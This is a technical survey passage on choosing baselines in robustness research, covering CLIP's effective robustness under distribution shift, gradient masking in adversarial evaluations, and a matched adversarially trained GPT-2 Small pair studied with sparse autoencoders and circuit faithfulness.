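Even with the right reference data, a model can be called robust only to the kind of change tested. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2023) compared 83 CLIP models with 127 other ImageNet classifiers on subsets of ImageNet pictures that differ from the typical one in a single respect. Relative to their overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better on six of ten factors, including unusual colour, shape and texture, but worse when the object had an unusual pose or was only partly visible. Training data also mattered, as CLIP models trained on LAION coped better with unusual shapes than those trained on OpenAI's data, but worse with unusual poses and backgrounds.

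The differences are larger for artificial changes. Wang and colleagues tested CLIP models on adversarial attacks and on synthetic distribution shifts, which include added noise and changes of artistic style. Across both, the CLIP models' raw accuracy averaged 11.8% below that of the corresponding ordinary models. But CLIP models are usually less accurate on clean ImageNet pictures too, and Wang and colleagues describe the effective robustness on these tests as comparable. An ordinary classifier can therefore be more accurate on noisy pictures without having higher effective robustness.

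Printing misleading words on images affects CLIP models in particular. When Wang and colleagues printed the name of a wrong class several times across each picture, CLIP's performance dropped by an average of 34.7%. Some units in CLIP models respond both to an object and to its written name. In a study of written words in images, a CLIP model would be the non-robust member of the pair.

### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

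Robustness to adversarial attack is harder to verify than performance on a fixed test set. It means that no perturbation within the limit makes the model err, but an attack only searches for such perturbations. Finding one proves that the model is wrong on that input, but a failed search may have missed one that exists. Showing that the baseline is non-robust therefore takes far less evidence than showing that the other model is robust.

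Wang and colleagues' results for two ViT-B/32 image transformers show how much the choice of attack matters. All attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, and the tests used 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The one-step attack changes every pixel by the full amount at once, while the multi-step attack is closely related to PGD. The transferred attack runs the multi-step search on a different network and applies the result to the model being tested. The query attack uses only the model's outputs to estimate which direction to change the picture in.

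| Accuracy under attack | Ordinary ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred from another network | 77.0% | 62.8% |
| Queries only | 72.0% | 41.0% |
| One step | 22.0% | 10.2% |
| Multi-step | 2.1% | 0% |

These models get 78.7% and 63.4% accuracy on the full set of clean pictures. A researcher who used only the transferred attack would call both robust. A researcher who used only the one-step attack would see the ordinary model appear twice as robust as the CLIP model, and might start looking for the reason in their internal mechanisms. The multi-step attack shows that neither model is robust.

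A weak attack makes any model look more robust than it is, but some models also withstand strong attacks without being robust, a problem called gradient masking. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and they fail when the gradient is zero or misleading. For example, a network might first round each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5, and raising it very slightly doesn't change the result. The computed gradient is therefore zero, and a gradient-based attack stays at its starting point. But raising the pixel by 0.05 gives 0.57, which rounds to 0.6, and enough changes like this may well cause an error. An attacker can find these changes by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient.

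Training can produce the same effect without any such device. Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a single-step attack, and the networks resisted only that attack. Anyone who checked them with that attack alone would have labelled them robust.

Several comparisons can reveal gradient masking. A multi-step attack should succeed at least about as often as a one-step attack with the same limit, because it searches more thoroughly. If it succeeds less often, the gradients are probably unreliable. Likewise, an attack with full access to the model should succeed more often than one that uses only the model's outputs or one transferred from another network. The results in the table follow the expected order, so they show no sign of masking. Adding more steps and random starting points should eventually stop lowering the accuracy. If accuracy is still falling when the researcher stops adding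 them, the true accuracy under attack is lower than reported.

Running the attack with a very large limit on pixel changes also tests whether the attack works. If every pixel can change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then do better than chance, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. If a model's accuracy is higher than that, the attack is failing.

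A model can pass all these checks and still have weaknesses that no one has found. Using a standard set of attacks at least prevents developers from choosing an attack that makes their model look robust, and the CIFAR-10 accuracies in Bunzel's 2026 list come from such a set. But the set was designed without knowledge of any particular model, so a model with an unusual component, such as the rounding step, needs to be tested with an attack adapted to that component.

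Gradient masking can mislead a study of internals as well as inflate a robustness score. A masked model and its baseline can differ in a real and repeatable way, for instance in how flat the loss is around each input. But that difference would explain why the attack failed, not how a network withstands perturbations.

### Robustness as a by-product of task performance

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) claim in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that language models become robust on a task by being good at it. If they are right, measuring robustness separately might be unnecessary. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six data sets, and presented every question in 24 ways, with rewording, different examples in the prompt, random characters or other changes that should not affect the answer. They counted a model as robust on a question if all 24 answers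 agreed. Across all models and data sets, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

Part of this relationship is unavoidable, since a model that is nearly always right must nearly always give consistent answers, but accuracy alone doesn't explain all of it. If a model answered each of a question's 24 versions correctly with probability 0.97, independently of the others, it would get all 24 right only about 48% of the time ($0.97^{24}$). On IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, the models scored 95–97% and gave consistent answers to 81–94% of the questions.

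The figure of 92.4% doesn't help much in choosing a baseline, because the six data sets range from film reviews to graduate-level science, and much of the variation probably comes from the difference between easy and hard ones. Someone looking for a baseline has already fixed the task and needs to know whether two models that are equally good at it can differ in robustness. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report one such difference on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b performed within one point of each other, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. With 100 questions, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. But on a separate benchmark on reading tables, some pairs of models were nearly equal in both performance and robustness.

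The claim also doesn't cover attacks, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues didn't test. In Wang and colleagues' results, ViT-B/16, an ordinary transformer, gets 84.2% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures but 0.7% under the multi-step attack. Consistency also doesn't measure accuracy under change, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 24 times counts as fully consistent.

If performance determined robustness, every non-robust model would also be worse at the task, so no matched baseline could exist for the same task and any internal difference could reflect competence instead. The two gpt-oss models show that suitable pairs can exist for rewording, but they differ in size, which could also explain a difference in their internals. A better pair would be two versions of one model with equal scores and different consistency. The researcher would also need a task on which the two can differ.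 On IMDB, even the least consistent of the nine models answered 81% of the questions the same way in all 24 versions, so none of the nine is clearly non-robust there.

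## How added baselines changed the explanation of CLIP's robustness

OpenAI's original CLIP models are about 6 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet-V2, a later re-creation of ImageNet, than on ImageNet itself, while most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points. Fang and colleagues looked for the cause of this robustness in how the models learn, and Crabbé and colleagues looked for signs of it in the models' activations. Both studies depend on CLIP models that are not robust. Fang's team trained these models to test whether captions cause robustness, and Crabbé's team later used them to check its own findings, two of which it withdrew.

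### Five differences between CLIP and an ordinary classifier

CLIP's two encoders turn pictures and captions into vectors of the same length, and they learn with a contrastive loss. For a batch of $B$ pictures with captions, let $s_{bb'}$ be the cosine similarity between the vectors of picture $b$ and caption $b'$. The loss for picture $b$ is

$$L_b=-\log\frac{e^{s_{bb}/\tau}}{\sum_{b'=1}^{B}e^{s_{bb'}/\tau}}$$

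where $\tau$ is a scale that the model also learns. The loss falls when the picture's vector moves towards its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch. A second term does the same for each caption and the pictures. To classify a new picture, the model compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a lion", one for each class, and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

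Fang and colleagues list five ways CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier that might explain its robustness. CLIP was trained on far more images (400 million), the images came from a different distribution, it learned from captions, it uses text prompts when classifying, and its loss is contrastive. OpenAI had already found that architecture and model size did not affect the robustness of its CLIP models. The number of images was also unlikely to be the cause, since training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

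To test the prompts, Fang's team tried over a hundred combinations of wording, class names and synonyms on a trained CLIP model, some padded with random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by as much as mixing in random guesses would have. Guessing can raise the score because the line for ordinary models is curved on a plot of untransformed accuracies. For example, a model with 60% accuracy on ImageNet and 23.5% on shifted data falls exactly on Crabbé's line. If it guesses on half of the pictures, its accuracies fall to about 30% and 11.7%. The line predicts only 10.6% on shifted data for a model with 30% on ImageNet, so guessing raises the model's effective robustness by about one point.

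To test the role of the contrastive loss, the team evaluated several image models trained contrastively on ImageNet without text. These models learn to match altered copies of the same picture. They had little or no effective robustness, so a contrastive loss is not enough by itself, though it could still help when combined with captions or more varied pictures.

### Captions and labels on the same pictures

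The remaining two candidates, captions and the training distribution, were harder to separate because the available captioned datasets contained different images from ImageNet. Fang and colleagues solved this by recovering the original text for ImageNet's images. Many of the images came from Flickr, where their owners had given them titles, descriptions and tags. An early release of ImageNet lists the web addresses of 14,197,122 images, of which 642,147 were on Flickr and belonged to the classes of the standard training set. After the team removed images outside that training set and texts with profanity, 463,622 remained.

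In the resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, the class name appears in the text for 94% of the pictures. But many of the texts barely describe the picture. For example, one picture labelled "drake" is titled "Reflected Duck".

The team then trained two ResNet-50 image encoders on these pictures, one with the texts and a contrastive loss and the other with the class labels. The caption model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the label model 48.7%, so directly comparing their accuracies under distribution shift would be unfair. But the team had also trained label models on random subsets of the dataset, and two of these come close to the caption model's ImageNet accuracy.

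| Training | ImageNet | V2 | Renditions | Sketches | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all pictures | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| Labels, 30% of pictures | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Labels, 40% of pictures | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Labels, all pictures | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% | 3.8% | 18.4% |

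A label model with 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet would average 10.2% on the shifted sets, based on interpolation between the two smaller label models. The caption model averages 9.9%. It does better on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and against random backgrounds, and worse on sketches and other renditions. Overall, learning from captions made the model no more robust than learning from labels.

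The two kinds of training also differed in length and optimiser. The caption models were trained for 32 passes over the data with AdamW, and the label models for 90 passes with SGD. These differences could have hidden a benefit of captions only if the label recipe happened to add about as much robustness as the captions did, which seems unlikely.

A more serious worry is that half a million Flickr texts may be too few for a text encoder to learn much language. The team therefore used the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captions, and kept it fixed while training a new image encoder. ImageNet accuracy rose to 38.3%, and average accuracy on the shifted sets rose to 13.1%. By the same interpolation, a label model with the same ImageNet accuracy would average about 13.0% on the shifted sets, so the better text encoder made the model more accurate but gave it no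 effective robustness.

### The same robustness without a text encoder

Fang's team also ran the opposite experiment. They started with YFCC-15M, a captioned collection that does produce robust CLIP models, and removed nearly all the language from the training. They first trained an image model on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method. They then searched the captions for class names and used the matches as labels, so a picture whose caption mentioned a church was labeled "church". They left out pictures that matched no class or several classes. This gave them 1,694,125 labeled pictures, about 11% of the collection, in classes that ranged in size from one picture to 280,351.

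After further training on these labels, the model got 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model with the same ViT-B/16 architecture, trained on all the pictures and captions, got 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models have similar effective robustness. Fang and colleagues called the first model, which has no text encoder, NoCLIP. Its labels still come from captions, but a simple word search was enough to extract them.

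Training with captions did not make a model robust when the pictures came from ImageNet, while a model trained on YFCC's pictures became robust with almost no use of captions. Both results support Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the training distribution explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help only indirectly, by making it easy to collect varied training pictures without labeling them.

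This conclusion involves some extrapolation. Crabbé and colleagues report an effective robustness of 4 points for NoCLIP, compared with 21 for OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP model. The experiment shows that captions are unnecessary for the smaller advantage, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat it on the pictures that produced the larger one. "Training distribution" is also a broad term that covers which objects the pictures show, their style, and how people selected them. Comparing YFCC with ImageNet does not show which of these matters.

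*CLIMP* (2026) poses a challenge based on architecture by replacing CLIP's transformers with Mamba networks, which process the pieces of a picture as a sequence. The best Mamba model averaged 35.2% accuracy on five shifted sets, 2.0 points more than the best transformer baseline. On one of the sets, two Mamba models did better than a CLIP transformer trained on a dataset 167 times as large. The paper presents this as evidence that architecture can outweigh the amount of data. But these are raw accuracies, so they don't establish a gain in effective robustness. Fang's team also attributed CLIP's robustness to the kind of pictures in its training data, not their number.

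### Whether richer captions add robustness

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) raise the main objection to Fang's conclusion in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*. They accept that varied pictures help, but argue that detailed captions and the contrastive loss help too.

The analysis starts with a toy problem in which each picture belongs to one of two classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$, and has two features. The core feature, such as the appearance of a cow, equals $y$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, because cows vary a lot. The background feature is +1 or −1 plus very little noise, because grass looks much the same across pictures. The background matches the class with a probability $p$ close to 1 in training, but only half the time in the test. A classifier trained on labels relies mostly on the background, because it is less noisy, and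 gets at most two thirds of the test pictures right.

A contrastive model with linear encoders behaves differently if its captions describe everything in the picture. Its score for class $y'$ is approximately

$$y'\,\big[(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{core}}+(2p-1)\,z_{\text{background}}\big]$$

The noise now increases the weight of the core feature. The model has to use the details that vary between cows to match a picture of a spotted brown cow with its own caption rather than another cow's. With $\sigma^2=1$ and $p$ close to 1, the core feature has a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 1. If the background contradicts the class, the model is right whenever the noise in the core feature, measured in the direction of the correct class, is above −0.5, which happens 69% of the time. If the background agrees with the class, the noise only has to be above −1.5, which happens 93% of the time.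 Average accuracy is 81%, and no model could exceed 85%.

This advantage depends on detailed captions. If the captions mention only "cow" and "grass", both weights are 1, and accuracy on the contradictory pictures falls from 69% to 50%. In a second toy problem, the model also learns about one class from pictures of another. For example, it learns that trees are not always green from a caption that mentions a leafless tree behind a wolf, which a classifier can't learn from the label "wolf" alone.

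The experiments on real captions are less conclusive. Xue and colleagues trained models on two captioned datasets and tested them on six shifted versions of ImageNet. Contrastive training gave more effective robustness than label training, and replacing the captions with bare class labels reduced it. But to save computing, they trained only a three-layer network on top of frozen encoders, which had learned most of their features beforehand. The contrastive and label models also had similar accuracy on shifted data, and the contrastive ones had higher effective robustness because their accuracy on unshifted data was lower. In one experiment, the team trained the encoders from scratch and changed the loss so that it no longer contrasted pictures and captions within the same class. Robustness fell, as expected from the first toy problem.

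In Fang's own experiments, when the captions consisted only of the class name in a fixed phrase, the contrastive model got 50.5% on ImageNet but averaged 16.4% on the shifted sets. The model trained on labels averaged 18.4% on the shifted sets, with slightly lower ImageNet accuracy. Captions without detail therefore did worse than labels, while real texts did about as well, which is the order Xue and colleagues would expect. But adding descriptions and tags to the titles did not improve robustness relative to label training. The differences are small enough that chance in training might explain them.

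The two positions are partly compatible. The mechanism in the toy problem relies on detail that a Flickr title such as "Reflected Duck" mostly lacks, so Fang's experiments do not rule out a benefit from detailed captions. But the direct evidence for that benefit comes mostly from small networks on frozen encoders. The evidence that robustness comes from the training images is stronger, and it comes from full-sized models with similar accuracy.

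### Three candidate signs of robustness

If training on varied pictures makes CLIP robust, the effect should be detectable in what the network has learned. In the first version of their paper, from October 2023, Crabbé and colleagues looked for this effect in 12 robust CLIP image encoders with four architectures. They compared these models with fine-tuned versions, which were trained further on ImageNet's labels, and with classifiers of the same architectures trained only on ImageNet. Fine-tuning makes a CLIP model less robust, but usually leaves it more robust than an ordinary classifier. The team examined each encoder's last layer, whose activations determine the class scores.

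The first measure, kurtosis, detects outlier features. For the activation vectors $h^{(n)}$ that $N$ pictures produce in a layer with $d$ components, it is

$$\text{Kurtosis}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\frac{h_i^{(n)}-\mu(h^{(n)})}{\sigma(h^{(n)})}\right]^4$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the components of one vector. If the components follow a normal distribution, the result is about 3. Suppose that 511 of 512 components look like draws from a standard normal distribution and the last one equals 20. The kurtosis is then about 99. If the last one equals only 5, it is about 3.8. The fourth power makes the measure very sensitive to a single huge component but not to a moderately large one. Crabbé's team takes a kurtosis far above 3 as a sign of outlier features, without fixing a threshold.

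A huge component matters only if the classifier uses it. The classifier multiplies the activation vector by a matrix $W$ that has one row per class, and in a zero-shot CLIP model these rows are the text encoder's vectors for the class phrases. A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, finds perpendicular directions $v_i$ in the activation space and a number $\sigma_i$ for each, which measures how strongly activity in that direction changes the class scores. The team defined the importance of a direction as

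$$\text{Importance}(i)=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\cos(v_i,h^{(n)})\big|$$

The first factor depends on the classifier, and the second on how closely the activation vectors line up with the direction. A model has a privileged direction if its most important direction is far more important than the average one. In OpenAI's two transformers, the most important direction responded best to meshed, flecked and perforated textures. After fine-tuning, it responded best to a martial arts gym in one model and a tennis court in the other.

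The third measure counts the concepts that a model represents. The team used Broden, a collection of 63,305 pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, such as streets, flowers, colours and textures. For each concept $c$, they took equal numbers of pictures with and without it and ranked them by how far their activation vectors extend along a direction $v_i$. The average precision, $\mathrm{AP}_i^c$, measures how consistently pictures with the concept come first. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. The count includes every concept for which at least one direction reaches 0.9:

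$$N_{\text{unique}}=\Big|\big\{c:\ \mathrm{AP}_i^c\ge 0.9\ \text{for some } i\big\}\Big|$$

The robust models generally had higher kurtosis, stronger privileged directions and more concepts than their fine-tuned or supervised counterparts. Crabbé's team described outlier features and the privileged directions they produce, along with high concept counts, as signatures of robustness. But all 12 robust models had learned from captions, while none of the classifiers trained only on ImageNet had, and fine-tuning replaced captions with labels. So the differences could have come from the captions, even though Fang's team had already found that captions do not make models robust.

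### Counterexamples in the first version

The first version already contained results that did not fit these signatures. For the ResNet-50 architecture, it reports these figures:

| ResNet-50 model | Effective robustness | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, zero-shot | 21 points | 507 |
| OpenAI CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 8 points | 311 |
| YFCC CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 1 point | 602 |
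| Trained only on ImageNet labels | under 1 point | 418 |

The model with the most concepts in the table has almost no effective robustness. Fine-tuning OpenAI's model lowered both its robustness and its concept count, so in that pair the more robust model does have more concepts. But an indicator of robustness also has to work for a model without a known counterpart, and no threshold for the count separates the robust models in this table from the others.

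The link between kurtosis and robustness had similar exceptions. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 still had 14 points of effective robustness after fine-tuning, but its kurtosis was only 3.4. The same architecture trained on ImageNet labels had 2 points of effective robustness and a kurtosis of 4.2. Neither kurtosis is far above 3, so the supervised model does not clearly have outlier features, but the fine-tuned model shows that a network can be robust without them. Among the zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32 models, the most robust had the lowest kurtosis.

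Crabbé and colleagues also tested Fang's NoCLIP. Its kurtosis was only 3.4, but it had a privileged direction and 621 concepts, and they counted it as support for their findings. When a study uses several signatures, a model that lacks one can still seem to confirm the overall pattern.

### Adding CLIP models that are not robust

In the November 2024 revision, the team enlarged the comparison to 39 models, including 16 robust CLIP models. The most informative additions were three ResNet-50 CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, which Fang's team provided. Like the robust models, they had learned from captions, but they had no effective robustness. The three differed only in the text paired with each image, which was the title alone, the title and description, or the title, description and tags.

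| | Robust CLIP, zero-shot | Fine-tuned CLIP | Trained on ImageNet labels | Non-robust CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier features | in most | none | none | none |
| Privileged direction | in all | weaker | none | yes |
| Number of concepts | high | lower | lower | high in two of three |

Non-robust CLIP models also have privileged directions, so these directions are not a sign of robustness. Since these models have no outlier features, Crabbé and colleagues concluded that their privileged directions must come from the other factor in the formula, the classifier matrix $W$, whose rows come from the text encoder. For instance, if the vectors for the class phrases all point in roughly the same direction, $W$ will have one very large singular value whatever the image encoder has learned. A researcher who tried to explain robustness by what the privileged direction represents, such as meshed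 or perforated textures, would be explaining something that non-robust CLIP models also have.

Similarly, Crabbé's team withdrew the concept count as an indicator of robustness because two of the three non-robust models represented about as many concepts as some robust ones. The team attributed high counts to learning from language. The third model, whose text included tags, had barely more concepts than the supervised ResNet-50. In Fang's experiments, training with tags gave 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 26.2% for titles alone and 27.8% for titles and descriptions, so lower accuracy does not explain the third model's low count. Crabbé's team suggests that tags may be less varied than titles and descriptions.

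The new explanation therefore also has exceptions. The model with tags had language supervision but not a high count. NoCLIP has 621 concepts, which suggests that a high count may not require a text encoder. It learned from 15 million varied pictures, and these alone might raise the count. One could separate the effects of text and pictures by training several models on identical pictures with different texts, as Crabbé and colleagues propose, and then repeating the experiment on a more varied set of pictures. For the original question, it is enough that high counts also occur without robustness.

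### What remains of outlier features

Of the three measures, only outlier features passed the test. Every model in which Crabbé's team found them is robust to the shifts from ImageNet, including CoCa, a non-CLIP model also trained on captioned images. Their absence is much less informative, because the fine-tuned OpenAI ViT-B/16 is robust without them.

The new baselines also make it less likely that outlier features are a by-product of the optimiser. Earlier work on language models had suggested this about Adam, from which AdamW derives. But the non-robust CLIP models and the supervised ResNets were also trained with AdamW, and neither group has outlier features. If the optimiser plays a part, it does so only in combination with some other condition.

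The test was narrow, however. The three non-robust CLIP models share an architecture and a set of training images, so they provide less evidence than three independent models would. The transformer comparison is still between CLIP models trained on large captioned datasets and classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. Training a transformer on ImageNet-Captions would fill this gap and take little compute, though the small dataset might make it a poor classifier.

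Differences in the amount and variety of training data are a bigger problem. ImageNet's standard training set has 1.2 million images and ImageNet-Captions has fewer than half a million, while the robust models were trained on about 12 million to 2 billion. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that large, varied datasets cause both the outlier features and the robustness. As support, they cite a study that found "massive activations", which are closely related to outlier features, in transformers trained on such datasets but not in those trained on ImageNet.

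The fine-tuned YFCC ResNet-50 may not solve this problem, even though it saw 15 million varied pictures and ended up with only 1 point of effective robustness. It has no outlier features, but neither do the other fine-tuned models. These include OpenAI's models, which lost their outlier features during fine-tuning and stayed fairly robust. The YFCC model may therefore lack outlier features because it was fine-tuned, and not because it lacks robustness.

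The decisive baseline would be a CLIP model trained from scratch on tens or hundreds of millions of pictures that are nearly as uniform as ImageNet's. Its architecture and optimiser should match those of a robust CLIP model with outlier features, and its captions should be similar. If Fang's team is right that the number of pictures does not create effective robustness, this baseline would be non-robust. If it still had outlier features, they would be a sign of large-scale training and not of robustness. A hospital that used them to judge a model trained on millions of scans from one type of scanner might then wrongly expect it to work on another. If the baseline had no outlier features, dataset size alone would not explain them, and they would remain a plausible sign of varied training data and the robustness that comes with it.

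*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* trained CLIP models only on natural images, and one of these may be a suitable model. Anyone with access to them could compute their kurtosis on ordinary photographs. A model would be suitable only if its effective robustness is close to zero. It might not be, because natural images from the web are still more varied than ImageNet and may provide some robustness to the other shifts.

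More recent work on CLIP has examined a related kind of outlier. A vision transformer computes a vector for each patch of an image, and a few of these vectors are much longer than the rest. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces these outlier patches to a small set of "register neurons". In OpenCLIP, an open collection of CLIP models, moving these neurons' outlier activations to an extra token that belonged to no patch removed the outliers from the image patches. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons did not. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) found that outlier patches are also unstable. When the surrounding patches changed, one measure of instability in CLIP ViT-L/14 averaged 4.4 for outlier patches and 0.8 for the others.

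These results are only indirect evidence about whether outlier features indicate robustness. They concern whole patch vectors inside transformers, whereas kurtosis measures single components of the encoder's final output. Outlier patches and outlier features may be connected, since the patches have extremely large values in particular components. But Crabbé and colleagues also found outlier features in ResNets, whose convolutional layers do not compute separate patch vectors as transformers do, so register neurons in transformers cannot fully explain these features.

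## Training a matched pair from one starting point

Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain the original CLIP models, so every baseline for them differs in ways that no researcher chose. Researchers who train both models themselves can match them far more closely. Elimadi did this with GPT-2 Small in a single-author preprint from September 2026, to test whether a model whose activations are easier to decompose also has smaller circuits. Most of the procedure would also work for other questions about robust models.

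### One checkpoint and one stream of text

Elimadi first tried to train the models from scratch on 9.9 billion tokens. The standard model chose the right name in only 55.4% of prompts like the one about Mary, John and the drink, compared with 50% for guessing between the two names and 99.7% for the released GPT-2 Small. There was therefore no circuit to compare. A variant trained against a one-step attack failed in the same way as the image networks of Mądry and colleagues. Its loss was 1.20 under that attack but 24.70 under a ten-step attack.

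All seven models in the final study therefore start from the released checkpoint. Each one trains on the same 1 billion tokens of web text in the same order, in 1,908 updates, with the same optimiser and learning rates. The standard model minimises the ordinary loss. The adversarial models minimise a mixture:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss after a ten-step PGD attack on the token vectors. The attack can move each vector by up to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average vector's length, and the weight $\alpha$ is 0.2 or 0.5. These choices give six adversarial models, and setting both the attack limit and $\alpha$ to zero gives the standard model.

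If both models start from the same checkpoint, the starting weights cannot explain a difference between them, and both begin with a working circuit for the task. But the experiment can only show how adversarial training changes an existing mechanism. A network trained adversarially from the beginning might develop a different one.

### Tests before any comparison

Elimadi set two conditions before looking inside the models. First, the standard model had to choose the right name in at least 90% of 1,000 prompts, and each adversarial model in at least 85%. All seven models passed, with scores of 99.4% to 99.6%. Second, to guard against gradient masking, each adversarial model's loss under the ten-step attack had to be within 0.10 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) of its loss under a one-step attack. Four of the six adversarial models passed, and the other two had gaps of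 0.104 and 0.153 nats.

Of the four models, Elimadi chose the one whose loss rose least under the ten-step attack, which was the model with the largest perturbations and the larger weight. Its loss rose by 0.362 nats, compared with 1.642 for the standard model. This means the attack divides the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 1.4 in the robust model and 5.2 in the standard one. The two models therefore clearly differ in robustness to small perturbations of token vectors, but they may not differ in robustness to rewording.

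A gap of 0.153 in the masking test may simply mean that a model is less robust, because a ten-step attack should do more damage than a one-step attack. Elimadi also used the same ten-step attack for training and testing, so a model could pass and still be vulnerable to a longer search. Running the attack on the chosen pair with 100 steps and several random starts would be a better test, and it would take little compute compared with training.

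### Simpler activations, and circuits that are only sometimes smaller

Elimadi trained three SAEs on each model's activations two thirds of the way through the network. The robust model's SAEs had a 2.65% lower reconstruction error, and the ranges for the two models did not overlap. On the name prompts, 1,196 SAE features were active at the relevant positions in the robust model and 1,612 in the standard one. The other two pairs of SAEs gave similar counts.

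The robust model's answer also depends on fewer features. By a gradient-based estimate, 276 features account for 90% of the total influence on its answer, compared with 343 in the standard model. But the robust model has fewer active features overall, so these counts are similar shares of the active features, 23% in the robust model and 21% in the standard model.

To find circuits, Elimadi ranked all 32,491 connections by a gradient-based estimate of their effect, kept the top ones, and measured faithfulness at a fixed series of circuit sizes. The table lists the first size that reached each level of faithfulness.

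| Faithfulness | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi counts a set of connections as a circuit only if its faithfulness is at least 85%. At 85%, the two models' circuits are the same size, and the robust model's circuit is smaller only at higher thresholds. Predicting a smaller circuit from the robust model's lower SAE error would therefore have been right at 95% faithfulness but wrong at 85%.

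The ratios of four and eight look more impressive than the measurements behind them:

| Connections kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 73% | 87% | 89% | 90% | 91% | 98% |
| Robust model | 61% | 91% | 97% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

With 1,000 connections, the models differ by four percentage points, and the 90% threshold happens to fall between them. At a threshold of 89%, the standard model would need about 2,000 connections instead of 4,000. The robust model's faithfulness also falls from 97% to 92% when its circuit grows from 2,000 to 4,000 connections, which can happen because some connections work against the right answer. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the robust model would need 8,000 connections and the standard model 16,000, a twofold difference instead of an eightfold one. The direction of the result is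 more certain than its magnitude, because the robust model has higher faithfulness at every tested circuit size from 1,000 to 16,000 connections.

The other models showed a similar pattern. All six adversarial models reached 90% with 1,000 or 2,000 connections and 95% with 2,000. Elimadi also trained a second pair on FineWeb, a different collection of web text. In that pair, the robust model needed 1,000 connections for 90% and 2,000 for 95%, while the standard model needed 4,000 and 8,000.

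Across the seven models, the number of active features falls with each increase in resistance to the attack, from about 1,600 in the standard model to about 1,180 in the most robust one. SAE error does not follow this order. Two of the adversarial models were almost equally robust, with the attack raising their loss by 0.495 and 0.494 nats. The first, trained on large perturbations with a small weight, had an SAE error of 1.124. The second, trained on small perturbations with a large weight, had an error of 1.143, closer to the standard model's 1.153. At equal robustness, SAE error therefore seems to depend on how the model became robust, though with only one run of each, the difference could be due to chance.

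### Why the date task cannot support the same conclusion

Elimadi repeated the measurements on the date task, Greater-Than. A prompt might describe a war that lasted from 1732 to 17–, and the model should prefer endings above 32. If $p(y)$ is the probability of ending $y$ and $Y$ is the starting year's last two digits, the score is

$$\text{PD}=\sum_{y>Y}p(y)-\sum_{y\le Y}p(y)$$

A perfect model would score 1. The original checkpoint scores 0.706, the standard model 0.671 and the robust model 0.442. The robust model again has fewer active features (360 compared with 563) and reaches 95% faithfulness with fewer connections (2,000 compared with 8,000).

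The robust model has also become worse at the task, which alone could explain the smaller circuit in this apparent replication. Faithfulness is measured relative to each model's own score. Suppose one main pathway contributes 0.44 to the standard model's score, many small refinements contribute another 0.23, and the corrupted prompt scores zero. A circuit with only the main pathway would have a faithfulness of 66% (0.44/0.67), so reaching 95% would require most of the refinements. If adversarial training only removed the refinements, the main pathway would have a faithfulness of 100% in the robust model. Its circuit would be smaller because the model had lost part of the skill. Elimadi therefore does not use this task to test the main claim.

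Using weaker adversarial training does not solve the problem. The most mildly trained adversarial model scores 0.609, close to the standard model, but it failed the masking test. The highest score among the four models that passed is 0.559. Another option is to weaken the standard model until it also scores 0.44, for example by training it on less suitable text, and see whether its circuit shrinks by as much. Any such method would have side effects, but if the circuit did not shrink, that would be evidence against lost skill as the explanation for the smaller circuit.

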